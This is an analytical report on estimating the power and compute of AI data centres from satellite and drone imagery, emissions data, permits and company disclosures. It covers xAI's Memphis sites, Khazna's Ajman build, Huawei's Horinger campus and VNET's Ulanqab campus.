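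Epoch AI's power estimates can be roughly compared with measured emissions without using the number of turbines. The estimates of IT power average about 600 MW for March to mid-August, or about 850 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. At that power, measured emissions for the period come to 1.0 gram per kilowatt-hour. For August alone, with 946 MW of IT power, the figure is 0.9 grams. Emissions therefore grew roughly in step with the estimated power, which mildly supports Epoch AI's dates. The match doesn't confirm the amount of power, since a site that always ran at 70 percent of the estimate would show the same pattern.

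Independently converting the measured emissions to power would require each turbine model's emission rate at the load it was running at, because low-emission turbines produce more nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour when they run well below full power. Even with exact emission rates, measurement error would leave the power estimate uncertain by about 20 percent.

The lower limit of detection is a more serious problem. Epoch AI dates the first 239 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 to 19 October 2025, but TEMPO detected no plume until December. At 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, a site of that size would emit about 310 kg an hour, which may have been too little to stand out over a city. The researchers state that emissions at the permit level of 47 kg an hour would be undetectable. Once xAI replaces the trailers with permanent turbines that meet their limits, it could generate 1.2 GW at Southaven without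 a plume that TEMPO can detect. A detected plume is good evidence that someone is burning a lot of gas without controls, but the lack of one is almost no evidence of how much power a site is using.

### Heat as a sign of activity

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so they can show which machines are on. Ordinary satellite images record reflected sunlight, so they can show this only through indirect signs such as vapour or moving fans.

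Drones have produced the most useful thermal images in Memphis and Southaven. The Southern Environmental Law Center published images in April 2025 showing more than 30 turbines running at Colossus 1. In January 2026, Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a thermal drone over Southaven and found more than a dozen of the 27 turbines on site running. Several experts checked the images. Floodlight's count fits Epoch AI's estimate of 239 MW of IT power for the period, which would need about 18 turbines of the fleet's average size at full load. The count also supports the suspicion that xAI wasn't using the whole fleet that winter.

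Satellites can image places where nobody can fly a drone. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, published a 3.5 m resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company claims that the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant, based on the heat of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. This is the vendor's reading of its own product, and the release gives neither a megawatt figure nor the image's date. Each pixel covers about 12 m², so a chiller fills only two or three pixels. That should be enough to show whether a row of chillers is warm, but not to count their fans.

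A month later, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) went further and promised investors they could see a site go live days or weeks before its owner announced it, "regardless of weather". The timing claim is plausible, but the weather claim is not, because clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light. Frequent coverage was also difficult because SatVu did not launch its second satellite until March 2026.

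Estimating megawatts from a thermal image is harder than telling whether equipment is running. Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers it counted at Colossus 2 in September 2025 could remove 200 MW of heat. If each chiller covers 30 m² and its surface is 10°C warmer than its surroundings, it radiates about 60 watts per square metre more than it would at the surrounding temperature. All 121 would then radiate an extra 0.2 MW, a thousandth of their estimated capacity. Nearly all the rest of the heat leaves in moving air, which a thermal camera barely detects. To calculate the total, an analyst would need to know how much air the fans move, which a thermal image doesn't show.

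Cooling towers are even harder to read, because evaporation may keep them only slightly warmer than the air. Side-mounted units are also hard to read, as SynMax found with the longer hall at Fairwater.

A bitcoin mine is a favourable subject for thermal imaging, so SatVu's image doesn't show that the method would work as well on an AI site with liquid cooling. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging among the topics for future research. A proper test of any conversion from heat to power load would need thermal images of several sites whose metered load at that moment is known, ideally including the same site at different loads. Until analysts have such results for a given type of cooling, heat is best treated as evidence that equipment is running and of roughly which equipment it is.

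### What remains when a site moves to the grid

Epoch AI has noted that many AI data centers start on gas and connect to the grid later, or use both. Colossus 1 has already moved mostly to grid power. Its 12 remaining turbines would emit about 180 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour if they all ran at full power without controls, a third of the lowest rate that TEMPO detected at Southaven. The method would therefore probably detect no plume from the site, despite its 276,000 H100e. The gas for its grid power is burned elsewhere, at power stations that also supply other customers.

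The turbine count also stops being a reliable guide to power use, since the remaining turbines may run daily or only as backup. Substations become more informative, because most of the power now has to pass through them. Cooling equipment and heat remain as useful as before, because a chip gives off the same heat whatever the source of its electricity.

South Korea's GEMS, an instrument similar to TEMPO launched in 2020, measures nitrogen dioxide hourly in daylight over much of Asia, including most of China's populated area. Its pixels are about 7 by 8 km, roughly six times the area of TEMPO's, so a plume would have to be stronger to stand out. The European instrument TROPOMI covers the world once a day with pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 km. Gauld and colleagues expect that instruments with global coverage could support the same kind of analysis.

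The method would still need a plant that burns gas without effective controls, observations from before the plant started, and a way to correct the result. The correction almost doubled the Southaven estimate, and it relied on public hourly records from American smokestacks. Without similar records for plants in the country concerned, an analyst would have to assume that the error there is the same as in the United States. A Chinese data center that takes its power from the grid emits exhaust only during occasional tests of its backup generators.

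## Company announcements checked against images at Khazna's Ajman site

Khazna Data Centers is building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the public information about it comes from the company's press releases. Analysts have far fewer records to compare with satellite images than they had in Memphis, where they could use a utility's figures, a regulator's emails and a stock market filing. The Federation of American Scientists checked Khazna's releases against free satellite images and found that one construction claim was almost certainly wrong.

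Khazna's majority shareholder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. In October 2025, Khazna was running 25 facilities with a little over 360 MW in total, according to S&P Global (2025), so Ajman's 100 MW would add more than a quarter to its capacity. In its first announcement, carried in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024), Khazna promised 20 halls of 5 MW each in a 100,000-square-metre facility. Khazna called it a multi-billion-dirham investment, while MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* put the cost at about one billion dirhams ($272 million).

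### The images by date

The Federation's analyst used Google Earth for the sharper images and Sentinel-2 for two dates close to events of interest.

| Image | What is visible | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and temporary white storage units | Nothing yet |
| 14 October 2024 (Sentinel-2) | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | 15 October: ground broken, operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
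| 16 November 2024 | The dark line is the start of a paved road | |
| 3 April 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east | 21 April: steel structures complete, initial phase due in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | A black layer, probably asphalt or waterproofing, and paler slabs on top, probably concrete | |
| 22 August 2025 | Thin metal frames near completion, with bare foundation still showing at the eastern end | |
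| 13 November 2025 (Sentinel-2) | A roof well under way | |

The Sentinel-2 image loosely confirms the ground-breaking, since it shows that builders were at work the day before the announcement. But the analyst needed the sharper November image to recognise the dark line as a road, and a road does not show that work on the foundations had begun.

The opening date was doubtful from the start. Khazna promised to finish in 15 months and to open by the third quarter of 2025, but 15 months from the announcement would be January 2026. The two promises agree only if the 15 months began between April and June 2024. That is possible, because the image from May 2024 shows construction yards.

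According to the Federation, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so 15 months was aggressive but not absurd. Crusoe's first building at Abilene, with about the same IT power, started operating 16 months after land clearing began. The images are better evidence against the schedule than the industry norm is. On 3 April 2025, Khazna had at most six months left and hadn't finished the foundations. On 22 August, with less than six weeks left, it was still putting up the frame.

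### Could the steel claim have been true?

The April press release, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the steel structures as "now complete". The Federation considers this impossible based on the image from 3 April. That image is 18 days older than the claim, which leaves a little room for doubt, but later images remove most of it because they show builders still laying foundations in late May and June and the steel only nearing completion in August.

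The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It may have meant, for example, that the steel had been made in a factory but not yet put up. Laing O'Rourke, the contractor at Ajman, uses prefabricated parts. Its *Khazna Data Centres* mentions 150 "containment modules" in each of two earlier projects for Khazna, but this is weak support for a prefabricated frame because "containment" in building services usually means cable trays and enclosures.

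Khazna may also have meant only the first phase, since the release mentions the steel and the "initial project phase" in the same sentence. *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, Jain's profile for a market research firm, gives that phase as 30 MW, which would be six of the 20 halls. The bare ground in April was to the east, so builders could have started with the western halls. But steel would then have to have been standing at the western end by 21 April, and the Federation describes only foundation layers in the images from the following weeks. Anyone can check, since the images are free and the Federation gives the coordinates.

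The more likely explanation is careless or optimistic publicity. The sentence containing the steel claim also moved the opening back by at least 15 months without mentioning the old date, and the steel claim made the delay sound like progress. Trade coverage didn't correct this. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025) repeated the steel claim and the new date without mentioning the 15-month schedule that MEED had reported six months earlier. An analyst who found the steel claim in several publications would still have only one source for it.

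### What each construction stage predicts

The Federation lists eight stages that an analyst can follow at any site. The table's last column adds what each stage is useful for, based largely on the American sites.

| Stage | At Ajman | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Begun by October 2024 | The start date and the most land the project can use |
| Data hall planning | Outline visible in October 2024 | The number and size of buildings |
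| Foundation work | Unfinished from April to June 2025 | Floor area and the arrangement of halls |
| Steel framing | Nearly finished in August 2025 | The pace of construction |
| Roofing | Well advanced in November 2025 | The opening date |
| Cladding | After November 2025 | Little, because walls barely show from above |
| Ventilation, substations and cooling | After November 2025 | IT power |
| Commissioning | Due in December 2026 | Whether the site is running, from vapour or heat |

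An analyst therefore learns the size of the building early but can't estimate its power from the cooling equipment until the last months of construction. The opening date depends on how long each remaining stage takes, and durations from one country may not apply in another. Epoch AI counted buildings at Omaha and New Carlisle as operational roughly five to eight months after their roofs were complete. If the Ajman roof was complete at the end of 2025, the same interval would put the opening between June and August 2026, at least four months before Khazna's announced date.

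Two things could explain a longer fit-out at Ajman. Khazna is installing liquid cooling, which is new to the region's data centers. Chips for the site may also depend on US export licences, and images can't show whether those have been granted. The US Commerce Department allowed the sale of advanced chips to the UAE only in November 2025, when work on the roof was already far along.

Analysts can avoid relying on construction times from other countries by comparing two sites in the same country. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* compares Ajman with a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, which will probably hold G42's chips for OpenAI to use. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings are to have 200 MW of IT power. In images from November 2025, they looked three to six months behind Ajman. But builders had started clearing the Abu Dhabi site in June 2025, about eight months after the ground-breaking in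 Ajman, so they had already made up two to five months. Epoch AI concluded that both sites were on track for December 2026.

The comparison relies on Khazna's December date for Ajman, because the images show only how far one building is behind the other. If Khazna is late again, the Abu Dhabi forecast will be based on a wrong date. If only 30 MW opens at Ajman in December, Epoch AI will be using the date of a partial opening to predict a full one. At the compute per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for the first Abu Dhabi buildings, 30 MW would support about 38,000 H100e, and all 100 MW about 126,000.

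### What an unfinished hall reveals

Satellites can't see how a data hall is arranged once the roof is on. The Federation points out that while the foundations are still exposed, an analyst may be able to see how the builders plan to install the racks. Counting the planned rows would give an estimate of capacity that doesn't depend on cooling equipment, a year or more before that equipment appears.

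The Federation suggests this method but doesn't apply it to Ajman, where four sharp images from April to August 2025 were available. The images would show traces of the layout, such as walls, trenches and supports, rather than the racks, which builders install much later. A rack is also only about 60 cm wide, or two pixels at 30 cm resolution, so an analyst might be able to count rows but probably not single racks.

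Even a perfect count of racks would leave the power uncertain. A 5 MW hall would hold 500 ordinary 10 kW racks but only 33 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which need about 150 kW each in Epoch AI's chip model. The layout can therefore help to tell an AI hall from an ordinary one, but an analyst has to know or assume the power per rack to estimate megawatts. At Ajman, the simplest use of the layout would be to check whether the building has 20 halls.

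Floor area is a poor basis for estimating capacity here. Khazna's 100 MW on 100,000 square metres comes to 1 kW per square metre, less than half the density of Abilene. Either the building is much less dense than Abilene's, or the 100,000 square metres include surrounding land. MEED describes the figure as the area the project covers, which fits the idea that it includes land. An analyst can settle this by measuring the roof.

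### What is harder to check in the UAE

The utility EtihadWE houses its power station in a white-roofed rectangular building northwest of the site, possibly to keep the equipment cool. The roof hides the transformers, so an analyst can't count them and could mistake the building for a warehouse if it weren't labeled. The station may also serve a housing development under construction to the east.

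The documents for Ajman don't make up for this the way the cooling tower permit did at Omaha. EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024) is a copy of Khazna's announcement. The only outside body that has examined the project is Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. ITWeb's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents for Ajman, UAE* (2026) includes Uptime's statement that the total IT load is 100 MW, which settles that Khazna meant IT power. But the certificate covers only the design documents, so it isn't evidence that the halls have been built.

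The climate also affects the power estimates. Khazna designs its new Gulf sites for a PUE of 1.5 or below, according to WAM's *Khazna publishes first ESG Report, establishes baseline for transparent sustainability reporting* (2026). At 1.5, Ajman would need 150 MW in total, compared with 140 MW at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4. The peak PUE could be higher still if Khazna's figure is an annual average. Chillers also lose capacity in hotter air, so an operator in the Gulf needs more of them to cool the same computers. Applying Epoch AI's cooling model without correcting for this would tend to overestimate IT power.

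### Did the forecast hold?

The Federation judged that the original opening date was not feasible and that December 2026 was much more realistic. The first judgement was right. Jain still listed the site as under construction at the end of April 2026, and on 19 October, Khaleej Times' *How UAE prepares AI data centers for heavy rains, extreme heat* (2026) called it a "planned" facility. The word is odd because the building's roof was well advanced a year earlier, but the newspaper is unlikely to have used it for a data center that was already open.

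However, the Federation published its study in 2026, after Khazna had already changed the date, so its finding was not much of a forecast. Images could have given advance warning only before 21 April 2025. An analyst using the April image would have been 18 days ahead of the company. The November 2024 image might have added several months, since it showed only the beginnings of a road less than a year before the promised opening.

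Epoch AI's page, updated on 23 November 2026, gives December as the due date for Ajman, but its evidence of the building's progress dates from November 2025. A single new image would be cheap for a site this small and could show whether chillers and generators are in place. Uptime Institute issues a separate certificate for finished buildings, which 22 of Khazna's 30 data centers in the UAE already have. If Ajman gets one, it will be the first outside confirmation that the halls were built as designed.

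## Applying the method in China at Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, is building a data center campus in the Horinger New Area of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and chip data to estimate that the campus has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Because these sources don't include an American-style permit, the estimate relies more on the cooling equipment than the Abilene estimate did.

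Ben Cottier published the full report on Horinger on 6 November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists the report and its main finding, that the campus has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Cottier and Bye (2026) published a condensed version, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, on 12 November.

### Three zones, but only two with AI buildings

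Huawei broke ground on the Horinger campus on 8 October 2023. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) described a plan for 398 hectares of data centers, substations, laboratories and production facilities, with room for more than a million servers. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing in the West, South and North zones to the same day. Images show that villages were demolished to make way for the campus.

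The three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, so floor area does not distinguish them, but their rooftop cooling equipment differs. In an image from 18 August 2026, two buildings in the South zone have many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In the North zone, one building has three towers and several small chillers, and Epoch AI could find no cooling equipment on its neighbour. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average.

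The tenfold figure probably overstates the contrast for Huawei's equipment. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, or 24 per rack, according to Epoch AI's study of the company's chips. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the server and network, so each rack would draw about 36 kW, three to four times as much as an ordinary 10 kW rack. That is still more than air-cooling units around the edge of a room can handle, so a hall full of these racks should need a lot more equipment than the North zone roofs have.

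The North zone could also get more cooling later. Building 4, in the South zone, looked structurally complete in February 2025 but lacked several cooling towers, which were in place by Epoch AI's next report on them in March 2026. By August 2026, the North zone's cooling had not changed for at least six months, which is not very long by comparison. Leaving the zone out of the current estimate is reasonable, but a projection for 2028 should be based on a new check of the roofs.

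### Moving fans, vapour and parked cars

A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI looks for signs that the cooling is working. At Horinger it relied mostly on coloured artifacts that appear over the cooling tower fans because of the way satellites record colour.

Many imaging satellites record the blue, green, red and other bands with separate lines of detectors, which pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. When software overlays the bands, anything that moved appears in a different place in each colour. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) calls the result "displaced ghosts in different colors". *Traffic Flow Estimation from Single Satellite Images* reports that a car travelling at 60 km/h shifts by about 8 m in images from WorldView-2, a commercial satellite, which implies a delay of about half a second between the bands.

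A large fan can make several turns a second, so its blades point in different directions in each colour band. The spinning fan therefore shows patches of colour where a stationary one would look grey. The patches are coarse because satellites record colour much less sharply than brightness. In a 30 cm image, the colour pixels are typically over a metre wide, so a fan 4 m across covers only three or four of them in each direction.

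Height can cause similar fringes. According to the traffic study, clouds have coloured borders because they are far above the ground, not because they move. Rooftop cooling towers are also above the ground, though by tens of metres instead of kilometres. Epoch AI saw artifacts on only some of the fans at each building. Since the towers on one roof are at about the same height, this difference is good evidence of motion.

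Moving fans still don't show how much heat the building is producing, because engineers run the fans while testing a new cooling system and wind can turn a fan that is switched off. Vapour is better evidence because it means warm water is reaching the towers. Epoch AI saw what looked like vapour above some towers of Building 1 on 5 March 2026, and none above Building 4. The weather is unlikely to explain the difference, since both buildings were in the same cold air. A crane was also still standing over Building 4. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 wasn't yet running at full capacity.

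Vapour is harder to see in warm air, so its absence in a summer image means little. That leaves the fans and the cars as evidence for the buildings that opened between May and August. In May 2026, cars stood in front of Building 4, between the hall and the enclosure for its backup generators. They show that people were working there, but those people could have been electricians or builders. Epoch AI used the cars to support the other signs.

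### The estimate, building by building

| Building | Zone | Counted as operational from | Evidence | IT power, running total | Compute, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 11 June 2025 | Finished exterior, moving fans; vapour the following March | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | South | 12 May 2026 | Finished exterior, moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| 5 | South | 18 August 2026 | Finished exterior, moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
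| 2 | West | 22 December 2026 (estimate) | Completion filing plus three months | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| 6 | South | 17 February 2028 (projection) | Construction times of similar buildings | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

Building 3, in the West zone, had not been started in August 2026.

The operational dates are the dates of the images in which Epoch AI saw signs of operation, so the buildings may have started earlier. Epoch AI has seven sharp images of the campus, and its timeline has no observations between June 2025 and March 2026. Building 1 looked complete in February 2025, so it could have started up to three and a half months before the date in the table. Building 4 could have started about two months before its date, because the March image rules out full operation before then.

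Building 5 adds 83 MW, nearly twice as much as Building 1 or 4, and about half of the campus's compute, but it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's evidence that it was operating is a finished exterior and some moving fans in one August image. If those fans were running as part of a test, the campus had 41,000 H100e that month, or less than 4 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI doesn't explain in its database entry why Building 5 gets so much more power than buildings that look nearly the same. Since the power estimate comes from the cooling model, Epoch AI probably counted more or larger cooling units there.

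### Rack occupancy

Cottier and Bye estimate that the cooling equipment on Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 could support 286 MW of IT power. The database lists 216 MW for the same four buildings because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, about 76 percent. Rack occupancy is the share of a data center's racks that have equipment in them.

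The IT power in the Horinger entry is therefore a different quantity from the IT power of the American sites, where Epoch AI assumes full halls. Under the same assumption, the three running buildings at Horinger would have about 224 MW of IT power and 107,000 H100e.

Applying an occupancy rate makes sense in a region where developers have built data centers ahead of demand. But this rate is an average for a whole district, including ordinary data centers, and may not fit Huawei's new AI buildings. Huawei could be filling them first because it makes the chips itself, or leaving racks empty because it can't make enough chips for its customers. The table shows how much the estimates depend on the occupancy rate. The middle column has Epoch AI's figures, and the others scale them.

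| | 50% occupancy | 76% occupancy | 100% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power of the three running buildings | 112 MW | 170 MW | 224 MW |
| Their compute | 53,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e | 107,000 H100e |
| Share of Colossus 2's compute | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Projected compute of all five buildings in 2028 | 93,000 H100e | 141,000 H100e | 186,000 H100e |

The comparison with Colossus 2 holds at any of these occupancy rates, but the ranking among Chinese sites is less certain. Cottier and Bye write that two other campuses, the data center company VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A change in the occupancy rate could reorder the three.

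### From megawatts to Ascend chips

The type of chip is more certain here than at most sites because Huawei owns the campus and makes its own AI chips, called Ascend. To decide which generation each building holds, Epoch AI used its estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after the sale, a month longer than it usually assumes. It assigned a mix of the older 910B and the newer 910C to Building 1, and only 910Cs to the other buildings.

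The three running buildings hold about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for nearly 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye write that Horinger has less than a tenth of that site's capacity, which is true of the central estimate but not of the top of the interval.

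Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power, 5.6 times as much as Horinger, but 14 times the compute. The remaining factor of 2.5 is the difference in compute per megawatt between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, cites SemiAnalysis for the same factor and concludes that a Chinese site with equal power would have only 40 percent of the compute.

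Cottier and Bye consider their number of chips plausible because it is about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which they estimate at 907,000. This check is weak because it shows only that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, which would also be true for a campus twice the size. It also uses the sales estimates that Epoch AI had already used to choose the chips.

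### What Chinese documents offer in place of permits

The most useful document for Horinger so far is a local government announcement about Building 2. It reported that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around 23 September 2026 and called this a critical step toward operation. The filing records that the construction passed inspection but gives no information about the servers, so Epoch AI treated the filing date as the date of structural completion and added three months for server installation.

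The December estimate for Building 2 may be too late. Epoch AI's images showed the building structurally complete on 7 June, with some construction equipment around it. Building 1 was running within 107 days of first looking complete, and the same interval would have had Building 2 running by 22 September, almost exactly when the filing went through. But the announcement implies that the building was not yet operating in September. Adding a fit-out period after the filing assumes that Huawei installs no servers until the inspectors have finished, and Huawei could have started earlier.

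Chinese environmental files can be as detailed as American permits. The environment bureau of Datong, in neighbouring Shanxi province, approved a substation for a data center of Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance (大同市生态环境局, *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复*, 2025). The substation has three transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, two in use and one spare. One MVA corresponds to at most one megawatt, so the two working transformers can supply up to 300 MW. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, that would support about 210 to 250 MW of IT power.

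The substation at Datong will be entirely indoors, so an analyst couldn't count its transformers from above, as at Ajman. The approval lists three transformers, one of them a spare. Counting the spare would overestimate the supply by half.

Huawei's projects go through the same process. *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (2025), which the design institute 贵州省水利水电勘测设计研究院 wrote for Huawei, is an environmental impact report on the substation of a Huawei Cloud data center in Gui'an, in southwestern China. An outside reviewer gave it 7 points out of 10 for the completeness and accuracy of its project description and its account of the surroundings. An equivalent report for the substations at Horinger would be a better check on the campus's power than any image of the substations' roofs.

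Company announcements need more caution. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports a claim by Envision, a Chinese green technology company, that it had completed its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, with support for up to a million AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that when SemiAnalysis visited a month later, Envision had built the first 120 MW and planned to reach 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027.

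At 120 MW, a million accelerators would have 120 watts each, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for a chip at Horinger. Even the full 800 MW would provide only 800 watts each. A million is therefore at best the maximum for the finished campus, and "completed" can only refer to part of it. The same is true of the million servers in the 2023 plan for Horinger. Another report says the campus will grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI considers that second phase unconfirmed and excludes it from its projection.

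### Building 6

The projection for Building 6 starts from a press report that the building can hold 100,000 accelerator cards and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT, the version with more and faster memory. It performs 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about half the speed of an H100. The calculation is:

100,000 chips × 76% occupancy × 0.5 H100e = 38,000 H100e

Epoch AI's running total rises by 37,000 H100e, from 104,000 to 141,000, and rounding accounts for most of the difference. The building would add 25,000 H100e at 50 percent occupancy and 50,000 at 100 percent.

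Building 6 has no cooling equipment to count, so the power estimate is based on its chips. Its 76,000 chips add 135 MW, or about 1.8 kW each. That gives about 275 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 475 for the three buildings already running. The newer chip looks worse because H100e counts only peak 8-bit speed, and Huawei made the 950's processor dies smaller than the 910C's, probably so that more of them would be free of defects. H100e doesn't include memory bandwidth, where the 950DT is comparable to the H100. Running models often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so Building 6 may be more useful for that than its 37,000 H100e suggest.

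The chip assumption could change the result more than the occupancy rate does. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027 and promises roughly double the performance. That is about a year before Epoch AI's date for Building 6. If Huawei installed the same number of 960DTs and the building's power and cooling could support them, the building would add about 76,000 H100e.

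There may also be too few 950DTs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 of them in 2026, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 at its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is at least half of the estimated output for 2026. Building 6 would need another 76,000 to reach the assumed occupancy. Huawei's production will presumably grow by 2028, but it must also decide how many chips to keep for itself.

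Epoch AI's date of 17 February 2028 is the average of two estimates. One is based on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. The other is based on a similar building at Wuhu, which took an estimated 550 days. The average implies that the shell was started in mid-May 2026, so the Horinger estimate alone would give May 2028 and the Wuhu estimate November 2027.

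Huawei now wants to build faster. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* describes the Wuhu building as a standard product that Huawei intends to copy, with over 90 percent of its mechanical and electrical systems available preassembled. Construction at Wuhu took about nine months, according to the Chinese technology outlet Pandaily. Epoch AI's figure of 550 days is longer because it runs until the building is fully operational. If Building 6 went up in nine months and then took as long as Building 1 to start running, it would open in mid-2027. The images will show well before then whether Huawei is keeping that pace.

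### Does the cooling model work on Chinese equipment?

Most of the test cases Epoch AI has publicly described for its cooling model are American, and the model's errors may be different at Horinger.

A fan of a given size moves a similar amount of air in Hohhot and in Omaha, but cooling towers are rated differently in China and the United States. Chinese manufacturers commonly rate them for water that enters at 37°C and leaves at 32°C, while the usual American rating assumes 35°C and 29.4°C. Warmer water gives off heat more readily, so the same tower would have a somewhat higher rating in China, even though the Chinese rating also assumes more humid air. Hohhot's dry air lets a tower remove more heat than its rating suggests, but the city is about 1,000 m above sea level, where thinner air carries less heat. Each of these effects is probably small compared with the factor-of-two error that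 the specifications already allow in the model.

The South zone roofs have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and how Huawei combines them could cause a larger error. If the towers serve the liquid-cooled chips and the chillers serve everything else, adding their capacities is correct. If the chillers are backups for when the towers break down or water runs short, adding them counts the same heat twice. An image of the roof wouldn't settle this, but thermal images taken on a hot day might show whether both kinds of unit were running.

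Xataka reports two checks by Epoch AI, which give 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators, compared with 286 MW from the cooling model. Xataka presents these as alternative estimates of the same power. If they are, the model is 6 percent below the first and 24 percent above the second, which is reasonable agreement. But if 304 MW is the total that the substation can supply, including cooling, the campus couldn't run 286 MW of computers, because they would need 343 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. The substation would then support at most about 253 MW of IT power, and the generators 192 MW.

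Another data center in the Horinger New Area would provide a better test. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) describes the approved design for its first phase, which has four data center buildings, a 110 kV substation and 100 MW of rack power. Rack power is close to IT power. Once the buildings are finished, an analyst could count the cooling units, run Epoch AI's model without adjusting it, and compare the result with 100 MW. The climate is the same as at Huawei's campus, and the equipment may come from the same suppliers. The 100 MW is a design figure, so a mismatch could also mean that the developer did not follow the design.

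The Galaxy campus would be a harder test, because people from SemiAnalysis have been inside it and reported 120 MW for the first phase. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, so the campus doesn't need a conventional central chiller plant. An analyst would first have to identify the outdoor units correctly, which Epoch AI failed to do at Fairwater. A good result there would show that the model works on a new Chinese design, but it would be weak evidence that the model works on Horinger's mix of towers and chillers.

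Building 6 will allow a test of Epoch AI's cooling model at Horinger itself. Epoch AI's figures imply that 100,000 chips need about 178 MW, three times what the model gives for each of Buildings 1, 2 and 4 before applying the occupancy rate. If the model gives about 178 MW for the cooling equipment on the finished roof, the press report and the model will support each other. If it gives about 60 MW, either the building can't hold 100,000 chips or the model underestimates the capacity of Huawei's cooling equipment. In the second case, the estimates for the older buildings are also too low.

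## Megawatts without known chips or users at VNET's Ulanqab campus

Huawei owns the Horinger campus and makes its own chips, so Epoch AI could infer the hardware there with some confidence. Epoch AI knows much less about VNET's campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, about 350 km northwest of Beijing. VNET is a Chinese company that rents data center space, with power and cooling, to customers who bring their own servers. Epoch AI has not confirmed who those customers are or which chips they use.

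Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e of compute. The power estimate comes from the cooling model, and the compute estimate assumes that the halls are full of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both the owner and the user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative". Globaia's *The Build-out* explains that this is the lowest of Epoch AI's three confidence levels, below "confident" and "likely".

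### Opening dates from a three-month rule

Epoch AI judges from satellite images when a building is structurally complete, then allows three months for fit-out. The last column below shows when the buildings would have opened if fit-out took six months.

| Buildings | Structurally complete | Counted as operational from | IT power, running total | Compute, running total | Opening with a six-month fit-out |
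|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 38 MW | 21,000 H100e | October 2025 |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | 1 November 2025 | 171 MW | 94,000 H100e | February 2026 |
| 4 | September 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | March 2026 |

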